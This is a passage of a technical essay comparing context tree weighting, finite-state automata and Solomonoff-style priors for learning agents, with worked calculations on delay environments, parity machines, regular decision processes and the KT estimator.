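On the Even Process, the correct two-state machine had 99.41% of the posterior weight after 64 symbols and 99.998% after 16,384. It first became the most probable at 32 symbols, though the tested lengths were all powers of two. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The best one-state machine, a coin that shows a 1 two thirds of the time, uses about 0.25 bits more per symbol than the correct machine. The correct machine starts with a penalty of 5.8 bits for its second state and loses another bit because its start state is unknown. It should recover these 6.8 bits after about 27 symbols.

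The Golden Mean Process, a two-state process that never produces two zeros in a row, was harder to identify. The correct machine had only 78.7% of the weight after 64 symbols. Strelioff and Crutchfield also tried a source for which every PDFA needs infinitely many states. After 16,384 symbols, five five-state machines had similar weights, the largest being 8.63%. The mixture still gave an accurate estimate of the source's entropy rate, the average number of unpredictable bits per symbol.

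The library leaves out many ordinary processes. It contains only machines whose states would remain distinguishable if every arrow out of a state were equally likely, so states must differ in which sequences they allow, not just in their probabilities. The three-leaf tree used earlier to explain CTW allows every sequence, so the only machine in the library that resembles it is a single coin. Strelioff and Crutchfield planned to lift this restriction in a sequel. Enumeration also soon becomes impractical, since the library has about two billion machines with up to eight states.

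### Regular decision processes

In 2019, Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced regular decision processes (RDPs), environments in which the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the state of a hidden finite automaton that reads the agent's actions and observations. The parity machine is an RDP. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that may enter a restricted area only if it has previously asked for permission and received it.

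An agent that knows the automaton can always work out the hidden state from the history and then plan as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The Tiger problem is outside this class. Its reports are unreliable, so the chance that the tiger is behind the left door depends on how many more reports have named the left door than the right. No finite automaton can track that difference exactly, because it has no upper limit.

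*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) presents the first algorithm for learning in RDPs from a fixed record of past behaviour with a proven limit on the data it needs. The algorithm, RegORL, reconstructs the automaton and then plans with it. Deb and colleagues explain that its data requirement is polynomial in the number of automaton states, the episode length, and the numbers of actions and observations. The requirement also rises as the states become harder to tell apart, and this factor can be far larger than the polynomial one.

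### How distinguishable the states are

The learner has to decide from data whether two histories lead to the same state. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) measures how hard this is by having an agent act at random after each history and comparing the probabilities of every possible future. If two histories are not equivalent, the probability of at least one future must differ between them by more than a threshold $\mu$, called the distinguishability. For the parity machine, $\mu$ can be close to 1/2, because a random agent asks half the time and the answer is then certain.

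Suppose instead that the machine outputs its answer only at the end of an episode of 20 coin flips. After the first flip, each sequence of the remaining 19 has a probability of about one in 500,000, so no single future can differ in probability by more than that. The automaton has two states per position, or about 40 states, yet $1/\mu$ is over 500,000, and each additional flip doubles $1/\mu$.

*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) defines distinguishability for any chosen measure of distance between the futures of two states, which allows single futures to be replaced with patterns that cover many of them. Deb and colleagues prove that the original measure can shrink to about $2^{-H}$ for episodes of length $H$. They illustrate this with the T-maze, where an agent sees at the start whether the goal lies up or down, then walks along a corridor of random, irrelevant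 observations before choosing. Their algorithm compares the total probability of all futures that contain certain events in a certain order, such as a turn upwards followed by a reward, so the random observations in between no longer matter. In some environments, this reduces the data required by a factor exponential in the episode length.

Such patterns do not help with every automaton. The 2021 paper adapts a hardness proof for PDFAs that relies on the noisy parity problem. In that problem, each label is 1 if a hidden subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones, and random noise flips some of the labels. An automaton with about $2n$ states can produce the labels, and specifying the subset takes only $n$ bits, so a mixture over all subsets would need little data to predict well. Cryptographers nevertheless assume that no fast algorithm can find the subset, and a state-count prior does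 not remove this computational obstacle.

Learning is easier when only the rewards depend on the automaton and the agent can observe everything else. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) studies this case with an algorithm called QR-Max, which learns the environment and the automaton separately. With $|S|$ observed states, $|A|$ actions and $|Q|$ automaton states, the number of samples it needs before every part of the model is reliable is at most

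$$|S||A|\,m_E + |S||Q|\,m_Q$$

where $m_E$ and $m_Q$ are the numbers of samples per part. The total grows linearly with the number of automaton states, and if the automaton and its rewards are deterministic, $m_Q = 1$. With 100 observed states, 4 actions and 10 automaton states, the automaton then needs at most 1,000 samples. But assigning a sample to an automaton state requires knowing which state the automaton is in, and working this out is the hard part of a general RDP.

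### When the data can never decide

Distinguishability can also be exactly zero under the agent's own behaviour. An agent in the parity machine that always waits sees only fair coin flips, so a one-state coin fits its data as well as the two-state machine does. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves that if two models give the same probability to every history that a policy can produce, the ratio of their posterior weights never changes from its prior value. Under a penalty of $e^{-4|M|}$, the fair coin would always be about 55 times as probable as the parity machine.

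Visiting every state does not prevent this. Murjani and Patel use a small T-maze in which one model stores the first observation and another does not. An agent that always waits reaches both states that store the observation, each with probability 1/2, but never takes the action that would distinguish the models. They also computed the measure RegORL relies on in four small environments, and it was exactly zero in three of them. RegORL's data requirement is proportional to the inverse of this measure, so its guarantee does not apply in those three.

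Finite automata also allow a fast test for whether a policy can separate two models. The test runs both automata side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states where the models predict different results for an action the policy sometimes takes. If the agent can try other actions, the same test finds the shortest experiment that would tell the models apart.

When the revealing action works only after several correct steps along a corridor, each additional step roughly halves the chance that an agent acting at random finds it. With a corridor of depth eight and five attempts, the planned experiment typically produced odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the correct model, while random actions produced odds of about 1.15 to 1. But the test needs both models as input, so a learner has to come up with the larger automaton before it can look for evidence in its favour.

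## How far apart can tree size, state count and program length be?

Tree size, state count and program length can be arbitrarily far apart. If an environment repeats an earlier action after a delay, lengthening the delay adds at most a few bits to the program. But each additional step of delay doubles the number of states in an automaton and quadruples the number of leaves in a suffix tree. In the other direction, the shortest program for a tree is at most a fixed number of bits longer than its tree code.

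### Repeating an old action

Suppose actions and percepts are single bits, the agent acts at random, and each percept repeats the action from $k$ cycles earlier. The sizes below follow from the definitions.

When a suffix tree predicts the percept $x_t$, the latest bit in the history is the current action $a_t$. Before it come $x_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$, $x_{t-2}$ and so on, which puts $a_{t-k}$ exactly $2k+1$ places back. Every branch must therefore reach depth $2k+1$, which gives the tree $2^{2k+1}$ leaves. All these contexts occur equally often, because the percepts among the last $2k+1$ bits are copies of actions from even further back, so the bits behave like independent coin flips. There are therefore no unused contexts to reduce the penalty, and the history takes thousands of cycles to visit every leaf even for $k = 5$.

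An automaton only has to store the last $k$ actions, which takes $2^k$ states. It can't merge any of these states, because two different patterns of $k$ actions lead to different percepts within the next $k$ cycles. It needs far fewer states than the tree has leaves because it doesn't have to store the percepts, which don't help predict the future.

A program that looks back $k$ cycles needs a fixed-length instruction and the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits.

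| Delay $k$ | Leaves | Tree penalty if $D = 2k+1$ | Tree penalty if $D$ is larger | States | Binary digits of $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 31 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 2,047 | 4,095 | 32 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 4 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4.4 × 10¹² | 1.05 million | 5 |

We can compare the automaton with the other two by converting its states into bits. The penalty that Strelioff and Crutchfield recommend adds 5.8 bits for each state after the first. With $k = 5$, the 31 states beyond the first add 179 bits, far fewer than the tree's 2,047 but far more than the three bits needed to write the number 5 in binary.

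The three measures depend on different things. An automaton with $S$ states can store $\log_2 S$ bits, so the state count grows exponentially with the memory that a rule requires. A suffix tree's size can grow exponentially with the distance to the oldest relevant bit, even if everything in between is irrelevant. Program length doesn't include the memory used at run time. A program for the delay environment also has to store the last $k$ actions while it runs, but storing them doesn't make the program longer.

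### Few contexts or a regular rule

The tree penalty depends on how many contexts the tree must distinguish, not on how regular the rule is. For example, the following rule is harder to describe than the delay but needs fewer contexts. The percept is a fair coin flip unless the last ten bits of the history match one particular pattern, in which case it copies the bit just before the pattern. A single branch down to depth 11 is enough for this rule.

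A tree that follows one branch to the maximum depth $D$ has a penalty of $2D - 1$ bits, compared with $2^D - 1$ for a complete tree. With $D = 11$, the penalty is 21 bits for the pattern rule and 2,047 bits for the delay environment. All 1,024 ten-bit patterns have the same penalty, whether the pattern is all zeros or irregular.

Program length can rank the two rules in the opposite order. A program for the pattern rule usually has to list the pattern, while a program for the delay only has to state a number. At depth 11 this makes a difference of about seven bits, which differences between the fixed parts of the two programs could outweigh. They are less likely to do so at depth 101, where the delay is 50 cycles, a number with six binary digits, and a typical pattern takes 100 bits to list. The tree penalties at that depth are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ bits for the delay and 201 bits for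 the pattern rule.

### A rule that has to count

Some short programs have no equivalent suffix tree or finite automaton of any size. Suppose the percept is 1 whenever the agent has taken its two actions equally often so far, and 0 otherwise. A program only needs a counter that goes up after one action and down after the other.

An automaton with $S$ states can't follow this rule. Suppose an agent first takes action 1 between 1 and $S+1$ times. There are more possible counts than states, so two counts $i < j$ must leave the automaton in the same state. If the agent then takes action 0 exactly $i$ times, the last percept should be 1 in one case and 0 in the other, but the automaton gives the same prediction in both. Any suffix tree can be turned into an automaton, so suffix trees fail too.

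How much this matters depends on the agent's actions. If the actions are random, the two counts drift apart and are equal only about 79 times in 10,000 cycles on average, so a single-state model that always predicts 0 is wrong less than 1% of the time. In the parity machine, by contrast, a suffix tree may have to guess every answer.

### Why the gap has a limit in one direction

For any fixed $D$, the whole CTW mixture is itself a computable environment. It is therefore one of the members of AIXI's mixture, with a weight of $2^{-K(\text{CTW})}$, where $K(\text{CTW})$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the CTW mixture. Since AIXI's mixture $\xi_U$ is a sum that contains this term, every history $h$ satisfies

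$$\xi_U(h) \ge 2^{-K(\text{CTW})}\, \xi_{\text{CTW}}(h)$$

The Solomonoff ideal needs at most $K(\text{CTW})$ bits more than CTW to encode a history, however long the history is. If the decoder for tree codes takes $c$ bits, then $K(M) \le \Gamma_D(M) + c$ for every tree $M$, so the Solomonoff prior gives each tree at least $2^{-c}$ of its CTW weight. Leonid Levin proved more generally that, up to a constant factor, the distribution of a universal machine's outputs dominates every distribution that an algorithm can produce. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) summarises this result.

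The reverse inequality would require a constant $c'$ with $\Gamma_D(M) \le K(M) + c'$ for every tree and every depth. The delay environment rules this out, because its program length grows with $\log k$ while its tree penalty grows with $4^k$. For a fixed $D$ there are only finitely many trees, so a constant exists, but it is roughly $2^D$ bits, which is about 2,000 bits for $D = 11$ and $8 \times 10^{28}$ for $D = 96$. For environments outside the class, such as the parity machine, no constant is large enough, because CTW can keep losing up to one bit at every question.

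### When the constant matters

The inequality $K(M) \le \Gamma_D(M) + c$ limits how much worse the Solomonoff prior can be than the tree prior, but the limit is loose if $c$ is large. If the decoder takes 500 bits on some universal machine, a tree with a penalty of 21 bits might have a shortest program of up to 521 bits. In a deterministic environment with one-bit percepts, losing an extra 500 bits is as bad as guessing at random for 500 cycles, so an agent with a short life could do better with CTW.

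If the fixed part of the delay environment's program also takes 500 bits and $D$ is large enough, the tree prior gives the environment more weight than the Solomonoff prior does for delays of up to three cycles, where the tree penalty is at most 255 bits. At four cycles the tree penalty is 1,023 bits, and from then on the Solomonoff prior gives it more weight. This crossover would come at a shorter delay on a machine with a built-in instruction for looking back.

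For most trees the two priors agree much more closely. If we draw a tree at random from the tree prior, the probability that some program describes it in at least $s$ fewer bits than its tree code is at most $2^{-s}$. This is because every such tree has a tree-prior weight of at most $2^{-s}$ times its Solomonoff weight $2^{-K(M)}$, and the Solomonoff weights of all trees add up to at most one. A saving of ten bits or more therefore has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

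A tree drawn this way is usually irregular, so a program can do little except list its branches. Program length and tree code length are then nearly equal, up to the constant. The tree prior is therefore a good substitute for the Solomonoff prior if environments are as patternless as random trees. The delay environment is an extreme exception. With $D = 11$, the tree prior gives it a probability of $2^{-2047}$.

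### Transducers and Turing machines

Zenil and colleagues compared which short strings weak and strong machines tend to produce. Their weakest machines were finite-state transducers, automata that write some output at every step. In this setting, a string's complexity is the smallest total length of a transducer's code and an input that makes it output the string. This measure is computable. One transducer copies its input and has an 8-bit code, so no string's complexity exceeds its length by more than 8 bits, and a computer can check all the shorter descriptions.

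Zenil and colleagues searched every binary string of 8 to 22 bits for those that consist of a transducer's code followed by an input, and recorded the outputs. They compared how often each output occurred with how often a large set of small Turing machines produced it. They did the same for 40,000 context-free grammars, which are more powerful than transducers, and for Turing machines with a limit on running time.

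The transducers also favoured simple strings. Among descriptions of 22 bits, the output 0000 was about 240 times as common as 0110, and a string of twelve zeros was as common as the irregular six-bit string 001011. Zenil and colleagues conclude that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the bias towards simple strings, even in these weakest machines. The Kendall rank correlation with the Turing machines levelled off below 0.9. In general, more powerful machines came closer to the Turing machine ranking. The time-limited Turing machines could reach a correlation of 1, but at the highest limit they were the same machines they were being compared with.

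The transducers were poor at telling complex strings apart. The measure based on the shortest description gave only 12 different values, and one that summed all descriptions gave 34. The transducers produced 294 of the 8,190 binary strings of 1 to 12 bits under the first measure and 1,038 under the second, while five-state Turing machines produced nearly all of them. The strings the transducers missed were mostly the more random ones.

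These results support using small automata as a rough guide to which short strings are simple. The machines were too small to show the exponential gap in the delay environment. The first transducer with two states appears at a total length of 16 bits, and a delay of five steps needs 32 states. Zenil and colleagues also measured a transducer by the length of its code, which is closer to program length than state count is.

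### Repairs and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several extensions of suffix trees. The table shows which of three environments each one can represent exactly with a small model.

| Extension | Delay of 5 cycles | Parity machine | Equal-counts rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no tests on the history | Yes | Yes | Yes | The designer has to supply the right test |
| Looping suffix trees | No | Yes | No | The learner has to find the loops |
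| Skipping contexts | Yes | No | No | Up to $2^D$ updates for each bit |
| Unlimited depth | No | No | No | Time per prediction can grow with the history |

**Tests on the history.** Veness and colleagues suggest replacing the latest $D$ bits with the answers to $D$ yes-or-no questions about the history, so that each node of the tree splits on an answer instead of a bit. CTW's recursion still works, so the average remains exact and the number of nodes to update stays the same. If the first question is "Was the action five cycles ago a 1?", the delay environment needs only one split and a penalty of 3 bits. The counting rule also needs only one split and a 3-bit penalty if the first question is whether the two counts are equal.

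The order of the questions matters, just as the order of the bits does. With eleven questions, moving the useful one from first place to last raises the penalty from 3 bits to 2,047. The tree prior also leaves out the part of the description length that defines the questions, which is now in the designer's list, so a split on a question with a long, contrived definition gets the same penalty as a split on a simple one.

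A longer list of tests is more likely to include a useful one, but Yang-Zhao and colleagues point out that the exact mixture is infeasible for a large set. Their agent therefore discards most of the tests first. For each possible reward, it finds which combinations of test results and actions make that reward unusually likely, then drops the tests that make no difference to this classification. Which tests remain depends on the order of the tests, so the agent repeats the procedure on many random subsets and keeps the tests that are retained often enough. It can still discard a test that is useful only in combination with another, because that test looks useless in any subset that omits the other. The mixture can't restore a test that the agent has discarded.

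In a looping suffix tree, a branch can lead back to a node above it, and the search for a leaf continues from there with older parts of the history. The tree can therefore skip an irrelevant stretch of any length. For the parity machine, the search can start at an "even" node and move backwards through the history one cycle at a time. A coin flip of 1 switches between the "even" and "odd" nodes, and a flip of 0 leads back to the same node. When the search reaches an earlier question, the answer and the current node together determine the present state. Four leaves are enough, however many flips have occurred since that question.

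*Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State* (Holmes and Isbell, 2006) proved that a finite looping tree exists for every environment in which a hidden state and the agent's action fully determine what happens next. It also gave an algorithm that finds the tree from a sufficient sample of experience. But the tree can still be very large. Loops don't help with the delay environment, because jumping back to an earlier node discards the count of bits already passed. The tree would need to merge separate branches at the same depth, which loops to earlier nodes can't do.

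*Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) extended the approach to environments with randomness. It added loops to the single-tree agent of Nguyen and colleagues and tested the result on the T-maze. In one version of the maze, every cell of the corridor produces the observation 101, so a loop on 101 leads straight back to the signal at the start. The looping agent outperformed methods based on long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network with a learned memory, and matched the original single-tree agent where only recent events mattered.

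Finding the right structure is harder than representing it. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* reports that its two algorithms for learning automata both found the best policy for the T-maze, while Flex-Fringe, another automaton learner, failed to capture the dependence on the first signal. Looping trees have also been difficult to implement. *Finding hidden state* (2013), a master's thesis, found Holmes and Isbell's published pseudocode ambiguous and had to build two different versions. Daswani's thesis uses loops to address only long-term dependencies, and lists large observation spaces as a separate weakness of suffix trees.

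A **skipping context** fixes the values of some earlier bits and ignores the others. If each node can split on any of the last 11 bits, the delay environment with $k = 5$ needs one split. The tree code then uses 1 bit to mark the split, about 3.5 bits to specify which of the 11 positions it uses, and 1 bit for each of the two leaves, for a total of about 6.5 bits. This length grows with the logarithm of the delay, as program length does.

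Skipping positions requires much more computation. Ordinary CTW updates 12 nodes for each new bit when $D = 11$. With skipping, it must update one context for every subset of the 11 positions, or 2,048 in total. At $D = 96$ there are $8 \times 10^{28}$ subsets. Veness and colleagues mention three larger model classes for CTW whose prediction time is also exponential in $D$. A designer could limit each context to at most two fixed bits, which reduces the number of updates at $D = 96$ to 4,657. This still covers every delay within the 96-bit context, but excludes any rule that depends on more than two earlier bits.

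CTW can also run without a maximum depth, so the designer doesn't have to guess how far back the relevant bits are. Veness and colleagues note that memory use stays of the same order, though in the worst case the time for each prediction grows with the length of the history. Removing the limit also removes the discount for leaves at maximum depth, which raises the penalty for the delay of five cycles from 2,047 bits to 4,095.

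If the designer already suspects a particular kind of rule, it may be easier to add that rule separately than to change the trees. Veness and colleagues show that a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over the models of both. For example, the designer could give CTW half the weight and divide the other half equally among 1,024 delay rules, one for each delay from 1 to 1,024 cycles. A delay of five cycles then has a penalty of 11 bits, and the code length in any other environment is at most one bit longer than with CTW alone. However, the agent has to run 1,024 more predictors, and they don't help with regularities that the designer didn't anticipate.

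## How do the predictions differ after a finite amount of data?

The Solomonoff mixture's total prediction error is bounded in any computable environment, however long it runs. For context tree weighting (CTW), the total can keep growing, but only logarithmically with time. If a small tree describes the environment, this growth hardly matters, and CTW's guarantee may be the better of the two for longer than any agent will run. But if the environment has a short program and needs a large tree, CTW may predict no better than chance for thousands or millions of steps.

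### Two limits on the total error

Under the Solomonoff prior, the expected total squared error is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For CTW, suppose that a tree $M$ with $L$ leaves and fixed leaf probabilities generates the data. Two results that Veness and colleagues prove for their agent then give, after $n$ bits,

$$\text{expected total squared error} \;\le\; \ln 2\,\Bigl[\,\Gamma_D(M) + L\,\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{n}{L}\right)\Bigr], \qquad \gamma(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z < 1 \\ \tfrac12\log_2 z + 1 & \text{if } z \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

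The term $\Gamma_D(M)$ comes from the tree prior and never changes. The other term comes from the KT estimator, which can lose up to $\tfrac12\log_2 m + 1$ bits at a leaf that has received $m$ bits of data. The sum of these losses is largest when all leaves receive equal shares. While there are fewer bits of data than leaves, $\gamma$ limits the loss to one bit per step, the same as guessing. (Veness and colleagues state the result in natural logarithms but take $\gamma$ from an analysis in bits. The formula above uses bits inside the brackets.)

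The abstract of the original CTW paper, which TU Eindhoven's *Context-Tree Weighting Project* reproduces, calls the same two losses "model" and "parameter" redundancy. It adds a third, "coding" redundancy, which comes from turning probabilities into a compressed file. The Stanford course notes *Context Tree Weighting* put this third loss at no more than 2 bits. An agent that only predicts does not incur it.

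For the three-leaf tree from the earlier CTW example, with $D = 3$, the tree prior contributes 5 bits to CTW's limit. The KT term adds 15.6 bits after 1,000 steps and 30.5 after a million. If the shortest program for the same environment takes 100 bits, CTW's limit stays below the Solomonoff limit until about $9 \times 10^{18}$ steps.

These limits also apply to the rewards an agent expects. For any fixed policy, Veness and colleagues compare the expected reward over the next $H$ cycles under the mixture with the true expected reward. The squared differences over the agent's life add up to at most $2H^3 r_{max}^2$ times the bracket above, where $r_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. For the three-leaf tree, with $H = 10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound allows a typical error of 6.4 over the first 1,000 cycles, on a scale from 0 to 10, so it guarantees almost nothing early on. Over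 a million cycles it allows only 0.27, which is small enough to be useful.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithmic term is unavoidable for almost all parameter values. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) notes that CTW approaches a lower limit that Jorma Rissanen proved for tree sources, about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each leaf. The Solomonoff mixture can do better when the parameter values are computable, because Rissanen's limit allows exceptions for a negligible set of values. The computable values form such a set because there are only countably many programs to compute them.

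The advantage is real for a coin with bias 1/3, because that bias takes only a few bits to specify. But for a typical bias with fifty decimal digits, the program needs about 166 bits to list the digits. The KT estimator loses only about 6 bits in the first 1,000 flips and 11 in the first million. The Solomonoff mixture contains a program that runs the KT estimator, so its loss exceeds the estimator's by at most a fixed number of bits. The program that lists all fifty digits would reduce the loss further only after roughly $10^{99}$ flips. The constant limit still holds for this coin, but in practice both mixtures learn its bias at the same logarithmic rate.

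*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the Solomonoff mixture can follow any computable mixture in this way, even when the data come from a coin whose bias no program can compute.

### A thousand zeros

When a long run of zeros follows an initial context of zeros, every tree sends all the data to a single leaf. All trees then make the same prediction, so the tree prior has no influence and the prediction depends only on the KT estimator.

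After 1,000 zeros, the KT estimator gives the next bit a probability of $0.5/1001$, or about 0.0005, of being a one. These small probabilities add up over many bits, so the chance that the next 1,000 bits are all zero is only about 71%, and for the next million it is about 3%. More data do not remove the problem, because after a million zeros the chance of another million is still about 71%. Whatever the data, the estimator gives an endless run of zeros a probability of zero.

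This is because the KT prior spreads its weight continuously over all biases between 0 and 1. It therefore gives zero weight to any single value, including $\theta = 0$, and Bayes' rule keeps that weight at zero whatever the data.

Hutter discusses the same problem with an old philosophical example, the claim that all ravens are black. He uses a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, so after $n$ black ravens, the chance that the next $k$ are also black is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which falls to zero as $k$ grows. Restricting the claim to a finite number of ravens doesn't help much. The probability that all of them are black is high only once we have seen most of them, while scientists accept such claims on far less evidence.

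One reply is to accept the weaker claim that nearly all ravens are black. Under the uniform prior, after 1,000 black ravens, the probability that at least 99% of ravens are black is above 99.99%. Hutter considers this reasonable but unattractive. The weaker claim is often enough for an agent, because it plans over a limited number of steps. The difference between "nearly all" and "all" matters when the agent relies on a rule for longer than it has observed it.

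The Solomonoff mixture doesn't have this problem, because a short program prints zeros forever and therefore has positive weight. The probabilities it gives to a one, summed over the whole sequence of zeros, stay below a fixed limit. The corresponding sum for the KT estimator is 3.7 after 1,000 steps and 7.2 after a million, and it grows without limit. (The sum of the squared errors on this sequence does stay finite, even for KT.)

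Hutter shows that after $n$ zeros, the Solomonoff mixture assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, to the next bit being a one. For most $n$ this is no more than about $1/n$, but it is higher when $n$ has a short description. A change after $2^{20}$ zeros is therefore more probable than a change after a typical number of similar size. Hutter argues that this is not completely absurd, because some events, such as the software problems expected on 1 January 2000, do fall on special dates. These peaks can't be too high too often, because their sum is bounded.

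### Reserving weight for certainty

The fix is to give some prior probability to the hypothesis that an outcome is certain. In Hutter's example, half the prior goes to "all ravens are black" and the other half is spread uniformly over the possible proportions of black ravens. After $n$ black ravens, the claim has probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and the next raven fails to be black with probability $1/(n+2)^2$. With $n = 1000$, that is about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under the uniform prior alone. A single white raven rules out the claim, and the predictions then return to those of the uniform prior.

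CTW can use the same repair at every leaf, because its recursion requires only a probability that depends on the counts. Suppose the KT estimator gets half the weight, and "always zero" and "always one" get a quarter each. After 1,000 zeros, "always zero" has 97% of the weight, and the probability of a one is about 1 in 58,000, compared with 1 in 2,000 under the plain KT estimator. If every bit at a leaf is the same, the mixture loses at most 2 bits in total, whereas the plain KT estimator loses 5.8 bits after 1,000 steps and 10.8 after a million.

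According to TU Eindhoven, Tjalkens, Volf and Willems presented ideas in 1997 for compressing text with CTW, including a "zero-redundancy estimator". Such an estimator suits text because many contexts in text allow only one next bit. With this estimator and two other changes, CTW compressed the test file "book2" to 1.875 bits per character.

Reserving weight for certainty also increases the loss when a rule fails. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) points out that the half count the KT estimator adds for every symbol keeps every symbol's probability above zero. The mixture with reserved weight also has this property, but if a one appears after 1,000 zeros, its loss on that symbol is 15.8 bits, compared with 11.0 under KT alone. The mixture's smaller loss during the run of zeros offsets most of this difference, so its total loss over the whole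 sequence is exactly 1 bit more than KT's.

The repair works only for outcomes that are certain, so a coin bias of exactly 1/2 or 1/3 still has no weight of its own. Hutter extends the idea to every special value that might appear in a hypothesis, then to every computable value, which leads back to the Solomonoff prior.

### Learning the delay environment

The tree prior matters most in environments such as the delay environment, where each percept repeats the agent's action from $k$ cycles earlier. The step counts below are calculated from the bound in Veness and colleagues, not measured in experiments.

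When actions are random, a tree with a single leaf can predict the percepts no better than fair coin flips, so this memoryless model loses 1 bit per step. For $k = 5$ and $D = 11$, the full tree has 2,048 leaves, and its loss after $n$ steps is at most $2047 + 2048\,\gamma(n/2048)$ bits. This bound equals the memoryless model's loss after about 5,600 steps, and from then on the full tree has more weight.

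| Delay $k$ | Leaves | Steps if $D = 2k+1$ | Steps if $D$ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 80 | 120 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 5,600 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 5.7 million | 8.4 million |

If the shortest program takes about 500 bits, the Solomonoff mixture needs at most about 500 steps in every row, since the memoryless model loses one bit of weight relative to the correct program at each step. The mixture is therefore much faster than CTW for the two longer delays, but could be slower for the delay of two cycles.

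Before the change, CTW predicts each percept with a probability of about 1/2, as if the agent's actions had no effect. The change is then sudden. If only these two trees competed, the odds would go from 1,000 to 1 against the full tree to 1,000 to 1 in its favour in about 30 steps. (The ΦMDP cost has a similar crossover between a blind map and the correct one.)

Even so, the new predictions aren't yet reliable. At 5,600 steps, each leaf has received only 2.7 bits on average, and the full tree gives the correct percept an average probability of about 0.83. That probability reaches 0.95 after about 20,000 steps and 0.99 after about 100,000. Once the delay program dominates the Solomonoff mixture, the mixture's predictions are almost certain immediately, because the program has no leaf probabilities to learn.

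The figure of 5,600 is somewhat pessimistic because it relies on a bound, and the exact KT probabilities lower it to about 4,800. CTW should change sooner still, because its mixture also contains trees that split only on the branches the agent has visited often enough. Reserving a quarter of each leaf's weight for the hypothesis that every bit is 0, and another quarter for the hypothesis that every bit is 1, lowers 4,800 to about 4,200. It also sharpens the predictions, so that after three identical bits a leaf gives a fourth a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.88.

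The tree prior causes most of the wait. If both trees started with equal weight, the full tree would outweigh the other almost as soon as a context occurred for the second time. A designer can't simply remove the prior's penalty on larger trees, because it also stops CTW from giving weight to large trees that match chance patterns.

### When no tree fits

If no tree within the depth limit describes the environment, the mixture approaches the best tree available. Willems and colleagues derived their bound for individual sequences, so it doesn't assume that a tree generated the data. On any sequence, CTW loses at most $\Gamma_D(M) + L\,\gamma(n/L)$ bits more than any chosen tree $M$ with the best leaf probabilities in hindsight. This excess per step shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, but the error of the best tree need not shrink.

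In the delay environment, a single bit of depth can determine whether CTW learns the rule. With a delay of five cycles, CTW eventually learns it if $D = 11$. If $D = 10$, the relevant action lies just outside every tree's context, and the bits inside the context carry no information about that action. The best tree then has a single leaf and predicts each percept with probability 1/2 forever.

Veness and colleagues note that if a mixture keeps predicting badly, its class contains no good model. Persistently bad predictions could warn the designer, but this pattern takes a long time to become clear. In the delay environment, CTW makes much the same predictions for the first few thousand steps whether $D$ is 10 or 11, so poor performance over 1,000 steps doesn't show that the depth is too small.

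Removing the depth limit solves only part of the problem, because CTW still cannot handle the parity machine. Willems showed in 1998 that CTW without a limit keeps the best possible rate of loss for every tree source and needs at most $2T-1$ records for a sequence of $T$ bits.

An environment can also fail to fit because its probabilities change. The KT estimator gives old and new data equal weight, so after 1,000 zeros it takes 1,000 ones to bring its prediction back to 1/2. *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) averages over many ways of dividing the past into segments and learns each segment's probabilities separately. With KT estimators, its loss grows in proportion to the number of segments times $(\log n)^2$. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) extends CTW by allowing the preferred tree to change over time. In a stable environment, both methods lose a little more than they would without allowing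 for change, because they give weight to changes that never occur.

### What the Solomonoff constant hides

The Solomonoff limit looks simpler than the CTW limit, but a designer can calculate only the CTW limit before collecting data, for any given tree. Hutter describes a length of 100, or perhaps even $2^{30}$, as reasonable for the machine-dependent constants in his results. A constant of $2^{30}$ bits could mean about a billion steps of random guessing.

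Hutter acknowledges that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, the program that translates code from one machine to another. The example sequence of 1,000 zeros may be that short. On a machine with a short instruction for "1,000 zeros, then ones", the Solomonoff mixture could predict a one next, while the KT estimator gives a one probability 0.0005 on every machine.

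He responds by placing our existing scientific knowledge in front of the data. The combined sequence is then much longer than any reasonable compiler, so the choice of machine has less influence. This may help a scientist, but an agent that starts with an empty history has no such knowledge unless the designer supplies it.

The limit can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose every observation is the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. The limit on total squared error is then nearly 700,000. But Hutter shows that once the first image has arrived, the limit on future error depends only on how many more bits it takes to describe the environment given that image, plus a small term for the time elapsed. In this example, those extra bits encode only a short instruction to repeat the image. Hutter knew of no comparable result for general priors or model classes.

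### Do computable approximations agree in the end?

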